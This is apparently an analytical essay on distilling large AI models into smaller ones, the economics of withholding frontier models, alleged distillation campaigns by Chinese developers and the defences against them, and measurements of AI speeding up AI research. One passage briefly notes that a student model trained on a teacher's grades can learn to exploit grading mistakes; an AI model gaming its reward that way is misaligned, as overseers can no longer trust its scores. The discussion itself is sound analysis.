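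Ordinary pretraining gives a model one right answer at each position in a text, the token that came next. A teacher model supplies more information by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a medical text reads "the doctor prescribed antibiotics". Before the last word, the teacher might put 70% on "antibiotics", 20% on "morphine" and 10% on "rest". From this one example, the student model learns that all three words make sense there and roughly how likely each one is.

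The developer adjusts the student's parameters to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_a p_a \ln q_a,$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $a$. The temperature, $\tau$, is a setting that flattens both sets of probabilities when it is above 1, so that unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use this loss and got their best students with $\tau = 1$. At that setting, a student that gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.89. If it matches the teacher exactly, its loss falls to 0.80, the lowest possible in this case.

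Training on text is simpler, because the developer needs only what the teacher wrote. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this works for code. The teacher writes programming problems and several solutions to each. Software runs the solutions and discards those that fail, and the developer finetunes the student on the rest. This takes a lot of compute because much of what the teacher writes is discarded.

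Software can't test some qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear. In those cases, the teacher can grade the student's attempts, and the developer uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it might find good answers that the teacher wouldn't have written. It can also learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes.

### What the student keeps

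Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each model by its cross-entropy, the same average surprise per token that Pachocki reported for OpenAI's models. They could predict a student's score to within about 1% from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the teacher's score. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's score.

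A better teacher helped up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse. This is called the capacity gap. The student has too few parameters, or too little training, to imitate what the teacher does, and it ends up with a poor copy of something too hard for it. So a small student may keep most of what a somewhat better teacher can do and waste much of what a far better one offers. (A few students in the study outscored their teachers, so the teacher's level isn't a strict ceiling.)

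All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the study covers only training on probabilities. Cross-entropy also doesn't show which skills a student has lost. Two models with nearly the same score could be equally good at routine code but differ greatly in their ability to complete a long proof.

### When does a teacher pay for itself?

In the earlier example, an hour on one chip earned $150 with the mid-sized model and $100 with the largest, so the developer was better off not selling the largest. Suppose the developer uses the largest model as a teacher for the mid-sized one, which improves enough to sell for $18 per million tokens instead of $15. The mid-sized model costs no more to run than before, so the same hour now earns $180.

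If the teacher costs $T$ to train and $D$ to run for the distillation, and each million tokens of the student brings in $m$ more than before, the developer recovers its money after selling

$$Q = \frac{T + D}{m}$$

million tokens. With $500 million for training, $100 million for distillation and an extra $3 per million tokens, $Q$ is 200 million, which means 200 trillion tokens. Customers would pay $3.6 billion for those. Anthropic took in that much in about six weeks during the first half of 2026, but a company with sales of $100 million a year would need 36 years.

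| Situation | Cost to recover | Student tokens to sell |
|---|---|---|
| New teacher, one student | $600 million | 200 trillion |
| New teacher, two similar students | $700 million | 233 trillion between them |
| Existing teacher, one student | $100 million | 33 trillion |

In the last row, the developer has already spent the $500 million and can't get it back. A large model that disappoints as a product can therefore be a cheap teacher for a smaller one, even if the developer never planned to use it that way.

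Even if a developer recovers the cost of building a teacher, the money might have been better spent elsewhere. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer that wants only one student and has no teacher yet gets a better model by spending all its compute on training the student directly. When they counted the compute for both training and running the teacher against a single student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A giant teacher is therefore worth building only if it has other uses, such as training more students, serving paying customers or helping with the developer's own research. This may not hold when the student learns from the teacher's text and grades, because a strong teacher can write worked solutions that aren't in any existing text.

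### Claude 3.5 Opus

The best-known account of a developer distilling its own model is also one of the least certain. In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its mid-sized model, but not the larger Claude 3.5 Opus that people were expecting. Patel and colleagues wrote that December that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. According to them, Anthropic used Opus to write training data and help grade outputs for the new Sonnet, which became much better at about the same serving cost. They argued that this left little reason to release Opus.

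They didn't name a source for this. Bloomberg had reported in November that Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than expected for its size and cost. *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a January 2025 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, combined the two reports into one account, in which Opus was disappointing as a product but valuable for training a smaller model.

Amodei denied it the same month, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this to rule out training data from Opus. But in the longer passage that BGR quotes, Amodei says Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, in roughly the first four months of 2024. That fits the original 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Patel and colleagues were writing about the October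 update. Amodei may have meant both versions or only the first.

The chief executive's on-the-record denial should count for more than an unsourced report, even if the dates he gave don't fully rule the report out. People probably repeat the Opus story as fact because it fits the economics well, but it remains unconfirmed.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

The evidence about Meta is much better because Meta itself described the process. In April 2025 it released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, as their teacher. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) reports that Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and that Maverick has 400 billion, with 17 billion active. Behemoth therefore needs about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick.

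Running Behemoth, the teacher, takes about 576 billion operations per token. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, so training Maverick, the student, takes around 102 billion. Just calculating the teacher's probabilities would have taken more than five times as much computation as training the student on them.

Meta avoided most of this computation through codistillation. Behemoth already had to calculate probabilities for each token during its own pretraining, so Meta used them to train Maverick at the same time. It ran Behemoth separately only for data that it added for Maverick. The drawback is that an unfinished teacher makes more mistakes. This may be why Meta varied the weight it gave to Behemoth's probabilities, relative to the actual next tokens, over the course of training.

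It is well established that Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick. Meta reported that this substantially improved Maverick, but its announcement has no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so it is much less clear how much this helped.

Meta also doesn't seem to have planned to keep Behemoth internal. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, the company meant to present it at its developer conference in April, then postponed it until June, then delayed it again. Meta never released it. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, a page of notes on his personal site, concludes that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly, though he adds "as far as I can tell". Meta, however, claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, which would suggest it performed well.

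The cost of serving is a weaker explanation for Meta withholding Behemoth than it would be for Anthropic withholding a model. Meta gives its Llama models away for others to run, so it could have published Behemoth's weights and left the cost to whoever used them. Meta probably held Behemoth back because it was disappointing, and by then it had already helped train smaller models.

### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

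By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was selling a smaller model that came close to its flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in agentic coding, computer use and professional work, at one-fifth of Astra's standard price per token. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of the company's results, which allow a comparison by task:

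| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $10 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Same score | Same score, at about a fifth of the cost |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0, offline) | 2.1 points ahead | About a seventh of the cost per task |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench Science) | 68.1%, at $23.80 per task | Lower score, at $5.47 per task |

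These are customers' prices rather than OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

A successful student would look like this, but the figures don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol is one, because a small model can also catch up with a large one through better data, longer training or more reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the previous version, GPT-6 Sol, and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna with "similar methods" to Astra, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), but that could just mean that all three went through the same kind of training. OpenAI credited those models' price cuts to two things that don't require a teacher: better inference and caching, which reuses earlier work when a customer sends the same text again (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%*).

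OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had just shelved over safety concerns. It could have used that model as a teacher, but this is only a guess.

GPT-6.1 Sol scores 6.4 percentage points higher on DeepSWE than GPT-6 Sol, but has the same standard price. Because OpenAI isn't charging more per token, it has to sell more tokens to earn back whatever it spent on the improvement.

### Did the best models stay internal as teachers?

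The Algorithmic Bridge extended the Opus story to OpenAI, proposing that the company had already built GPT-5 by January 2025 and was keeping it internal because it was worth more to the company there than if released to ChatGPT's users. Its author called this "pure speculation". If he was right, and other developers faced the same costs, the best models might stay internal permanently, and the public would only be able to use smaller models made from them.

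His main clue was that the leading models seemed to be getting smaller and better at the same time. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, had estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, while GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion. Hidden teacher models would explain this. But Erdil warned that his estimates could be off by a factor of two, and he suggested that OpenAI might have used overtraining instead. Overtraining means training a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost, because the small model is then cheap to run for years.

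Later releases went against the prediction. If OpenAI had a very large unreleased model that January, it was probably GPT-4.5, which it started selling the next month. It released GPT-5 in August. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship would go to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and to API customers within days. It released Astra nearly three weeks before the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the opposite of what one would expect if it wanted to sell only students. Anthropic also kept selling large Opus models.

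These releases show that OpenAI was willing to sell very large models, including one as expensive as GPT-4.5, but they can't establish what models it had internally in January 2025.

A weaker version of the idea is still plausible. A developer may usually have a stronger internal model to use as a teacher for other models, but replace it every few months and eventually sell many of these teachers. Anthropic's Model 2 may have been one, since staff used it to generate data, but that depends on whether any of the data trained a model that Anthropic sells.

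### Why sell the teacher too?

Some customers will pay a lot for a small improvement. On the scientific tasks above, Astra costs $18.33 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. If a failed task costs the customer $200 in wasted work, Astra is worth the extra money when it succeeds at least 9 percentage points more often. If a failure costs $2,000, an advantage of 1 point is enough. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that buyers want a good "price per task".

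Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that is right 99% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller because agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. Still, a student that looks almost as good as its teacher on short questions may be a poor substitute for it on long tasks.

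The student may also be good enough in one field and far behind in another. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding test at much lower cost. In scientific work, GPT-6 Sol must have scored below about 34%, since GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled its score and was still behind Astra's 68.1%. A laboratory choosing an OpenAI model in late September therefore had good reason to pay for Astra.

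Rivals limit how long a developer can sell only the student. Willison quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which at launch scored Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 on its general index and also below a new Meta model. Astra and Fable 5.1 were level when the company revised the index a few days later. If OpenAI had kept Astra internal and offered only GPT-6 Sol, customers with the hardest work could have gone to Anthropic. A developer can more easily keep its teacher internal when the student already matches the best model anyone else sells.

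## Does withholding a model stop rivals from copying it?

A competitor with an account can send a developer's model thousands of prompts, save the answers and train its own model on them. Doing this without permission is called rival distillation. A competitor can't do this with a model it can't query, so fear of copying is one possible reason to keep a model internal.

### What a rival gets from the answers

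A rival usually sees only the text written by the model it is copying, without the probabilities behind each token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects newsletter, February 2026) that rivals are really making synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from.

That text is still useful for training a student model. The student picks up the teacher's style, sometimes so thoroughly that its answers identify it as Claude. If the text includes worked reasoning, the student learns how to break a problem into steps. A rival can also target one skill, such as a particular kind of programming, or use the teacher to write new tasks and grade the student's attempts.

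A rival that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't get that model's parameters or the methods that produced them. It needs a good pretrained model of its own before the answers are much use. It also has to do its own reinforcement learning, where most of the cost is in generating its model's attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a follow-up from August, Lambert treats a stronger model's answers as the start of a long process. He thinks they help most when a developer moves into a field where it is far behind, and gives a physics benchmark as an example.

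### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American policy organisation SCSP, collects the figures and warns that they are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

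| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

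Anthropic says it identified the three companies it named in February with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. The switch is the most relevant detail for withholding because it suggests that rivals want the newest model and can start learning from it almost at once.

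DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. China publicly rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

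OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning around the time of DeepSeek's R1 model, in early 2025. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. It added that Chinese companies had moved on from extracting reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine synthetic data with later stages of training. Google similarly complains that distillation lets rivals reproduce its models' abilities faster and more cheaply.

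The American government went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four in the table, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. But some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025. It also lists Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for R1 and V3, whose original versions came out many months before Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or have merged lists from different periods. They may also have intelligence they can't publish. Still, errors like these are a reason not to rely on the advisory for its much stronger claim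 that distillation is the core of these developers' strategy.

### How much does such data help?

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert roughly estimates that the February campaigns produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training, so this is enough data to matter. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

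At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, that much text would have cost about $4 million to $10 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The usual remedy for rent dissipation is to charge the competitor more, but that is hard when the competitor poses as an ordinary customer.

Controlled tests are available only for much smaller models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, on reasoning from three commercial models. It then tested the trained model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

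| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the easy problems, training on a commercial model's reasoning raised scores by about 50 percentage points more than training on bare answers, but on the harder ones the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The untuned model's score of under 1% on school arithmetic looks suspiciously low. It may often have failed to put its answers in the expected format, in which case part of the gain came from better formatting. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning teaches a small model more than answers do, but we can learn little from it about a developer like Moonshot, whose student models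 can already do all of this.

The evidence conflicts on one recent frontier model, Kimi K3. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. A month earlier, Lambert wrote that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because the two models came out too close together. Moonshot could have collected the data in days, but it would then have needed time to train on it. The question can't be settled without Moonshot's training records.

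Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams that publish their training data have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and have sometimes done best with a smaller model that nobody expected to work well. If this holds for frontier developers, withholding the strongest model would hinder rivals less than it seems to, since they could still learn from commercially available models.

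### Defences that leave the model on sale

The most common defence is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI has done this since o1, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons at the time. Google also stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which Interconnects attributes to fear of distillation. Showing a summary of the reasoning gives weaker protection than hiding it entirely. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but generally more than from answers alone. Without the full reasoning, honest customers find it harder to work out why an answer is wrong. Academic researchers also lost access to Gemini's reasoning, which some prominent early work on reasoning models had used.

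Contract terms are easy to write, and API providers have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models. But Interconnects notes that no provider had acted against the smaller model builders who worried about this in 2022 and 2023. Such terms mostly restrain companies that a court could reach. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its Inkling model. Using GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken their providers' terms. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability still reached an American competitor through Moonshot.

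Identity checks most burden customers who have little money or no track record. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so a student or a two-person company has to prove more to get access. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which shuts out honest customers along with those who would distill the model.

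Detection seems to have improved the most. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the amount of data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The company limits how reasoning can move between accounts, runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or caps persistent offenders. Anthropic took these measurements itself, and it admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

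It matters a lot which end of that range is right. Lambert estimates that a typical dataset for this kind of training has about a million prompts. A rival that used to collect a million transcripts would still get 100,000 after a 90% cut, but only 10,000 after a 99% cut, which is roughly the minimum in Anthropic's own test for a successful attack.

Anthropic reports that its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the errors were spread evenly, a business sending a million requests a day could lose up to 1,000. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

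The American agencies recommend a harsher measure, subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. A customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it, whereas they would know if their request were blocked.

### Would withholding lengthen a lead?

Keeping a model internal is a more complete defence than any of these. Limited access leaves some risk because the chosen customers still receive outputs. An internal model's work can also become public, as OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts did, but those are finished papers, and far fewer than a rival would want for distillation.

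But rivals have other ways to catch up, so it is unclear how much longer the developer would stay ahead. The usual evidence is how far open-weight models, many of them from the accused companies, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on its index. Its figure for the period up to October 2025 was three months.

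Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models were catching up faster. They timed how long open models took to match an early closed leader in each era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, 4.8 to match Claude Opus 4.5, and 6 to match GPT-5.2. The two results are compatible because open developers can match any given model sooner while closed developers release new ones more often.

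Neither result isolates the effect of distillation. Suppose that having fewer chips would put an open-weight developer six months behind, but distillation reduces the lag by two months, to four. The lag would also be four months if the chip shortage put the developer only four months behind and distillation had no effect. Stopping distillation completely would add two months to the leader's advantage in the first case and none in the second.

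Other things also affect the lag. Developers read each other's papers and work out how competitors' products were made. Once o1 was on sale, competitors knew that long reasoning worked, even if they couldn't read the reasoning itself. Staff moves and pay probably put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It also argues that the developers with the most compute have made many of the most important discoveries.

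SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real progress of their own. By its reading of Epoch's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Yet the American agencies say large-scale distillation began in late 2024. If distillation were the main thing keeping Chinese developers close, the gap would probably have stayed narrow in 2025, though it might have grown even more without distillation.

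The measured lag also depends on how long the leader waits before releasing. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a matching open-weight model is released in August. The lag between releases is four months, although the closed developer had the capability seven months before the open release. If it had waited until June, the lag would have been two months, and outsiders would have concluded that open models were catching up. The delays before the general release of GPT-4 and Mythos were both long enough for this effect to matter.

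Anthropic's new defences could provide a better test. If they really removed 90 to 99% of the data, and the data mattered a lot, the accused developers' models should fall further behind over the next few releases. The test would be imperfect, because those developers' chips and methods will also change, and the developers may still be learning from other companies' models. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from a different newsletter, Interconnected, predicts that losing the shortcut would be only a temporary setback. It says independent developers would suffer most, while companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance would suffer less because they have plenty of their own data.

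### What a month of lead is worth

Suppose rivals would need four months to match a developer's model on their own, but only three if the developer sells it, because they could then distill it. The model earns $400 million a month after serving costs while it is ahead, and $100 million a month once a rival has matched it. The table gives the developer's earnings from the model in millions of dollars.

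| Policy | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once, no copying | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Sell at once, rivals copy | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Release one month late | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Keep internal for four months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying by rivals costs the developer $300 million. Keeping the model internal for the whole four months avoids this but costs $1.3 billion, and by then rivals have an equally good model of their own. Withholding the model would pay off only if one extra month of lead were worth more than $1.3 billion to the rest of the business.

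A short delay costs much less. If rivals need three months from release to copy the model, releasing it a month late preserves the full four-month lead and costs $100 million in sales. The delay is worthwhile if the extra month of lead brings in more than that elsewhere, perhaps through the developer's other products or its research. In this example, the risk of copying might justify holding a model back for a few weeks, but it is a poor reason never to sell it.

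The result depends on how much distillation speeds rivals up. If they would need 12 months on their own but only three with the model's answers, withholding would protect nine months of lead instead of one. The developer would still earn nothing from the model while it was internal, but the benefit to the rest of the business would be nine times larger. The one-month difference in the example is an assumption. Epoch's change from three months to four doesn't measure it and went in the wrong direction.

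### Are copying fears overstated?

Sceptics can make a good case that warnings about distillation are exaggerated. A rival needs a strong model, good engineers and a lot of compute to gain much from distillation, and Lambert thinks its effect is shrinking as developers get more of their models' performance from reinforcement learning. The loudest warnings also come from companies with a stake in the debate. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and in its February post it argues that Chinese progress, which might seem to show that the controls have failed, depends in significant part on American models.

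Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture. Closed developers would benefit from restrictions on open-weight models, which are cheap competitors to their own. Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would lead to limits on all such models, including those made without it. OpenAI denies that Chinese progress is an argument against openness. Critics also have little sympathy for companies accused of training on other people's books and articles without permission.

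Self-interest doesn't make the accusations false, and Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to stop distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Five trillion tokens at Opus 4.6's prices would be worth $25 million to $125 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Giving up that much suggests the company takes copying seriously, but it would lose far more by taking its best models off the market.

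Anthropic hasn't withheld the models it makes for customers. It put Fable 5 on general sale in June, the same month it accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign so far. In February, Interconnects predicted that a developer with an extreme fear of distillation would offer its models only through its own products, but that no leading developer would risk giving up its API anytime soon.

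## What is a better model worth to its developer's own research?

A strong model can be valuable even if no customer pays for it, because its developer's staff can use it to build the next one faster. Developers now publish figures on this, and some are very large. But a company can also sell a model that it uses internally, so the model's value to research doesn't by itself explain why the company would keep it from customers.

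### How a model helps build the next one

Most of the measured help is with code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they don't represent speedups of real training runs. The exercise is mainly useful for comparing models.

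Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to improve code. It proposes changes to a program, tests every version automatically and builds on the best ones. According to the announcement, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's servers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. For a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, that would be worth $700 million a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, but total training time fell by only 1%, presumably because that calculation had taken up about 5% of it.

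Agents can also start experiments, watch for crashes and analyse the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's experimenters were each running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. They were also using coding agents more, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too.

Much less information is public about using models to generate training data and grade outputs. Both uses could matter a great deal, and Anthropic used Model 2 to generate data, but no developer seems to have published a test of how much worse its next model would have been without this help.

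The evidence that models can design new methods is impressive but narrow. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

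Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model that was shown how each session turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be good at catching mistakes without yet having better judgement than researchers.

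### How much of the work do agents do?

Anthropic tries to answer this question with its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

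Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Overly generous ratings would inflate the figures for both months, so the increase is more believable than either month's figure, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

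OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

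The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. These figures don't measure the value of the inference, since researchers may treat tokens as free.

All of this evidence comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls such disclosures patchy and voluntary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data consists mostly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice.

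### How much faster does research go?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, tests AI companies' models without payment, though the companies give it access and free tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

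METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without the additional AI help would be 1.2. The research uplift is then

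$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7.$$

That is much lower than what employees report about their own work:

| Measure | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Their own output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Their own productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Amount of code per day, compared with 2024 |
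| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times | Pace of improvement since October 2025, from all causes |
| Benchmark trend including other developers' models | 1.4 times | The same, but for more than one company |

METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, citing its sample size and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. The code figure is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that merging 8 times as much code implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. According to a guess in a 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code is worth little.

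Even if the employees are right about themselves, the company could speed up much less. Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the whole job then goes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times faster. If AI makes 60% of the work 12 times faster, research goes only 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

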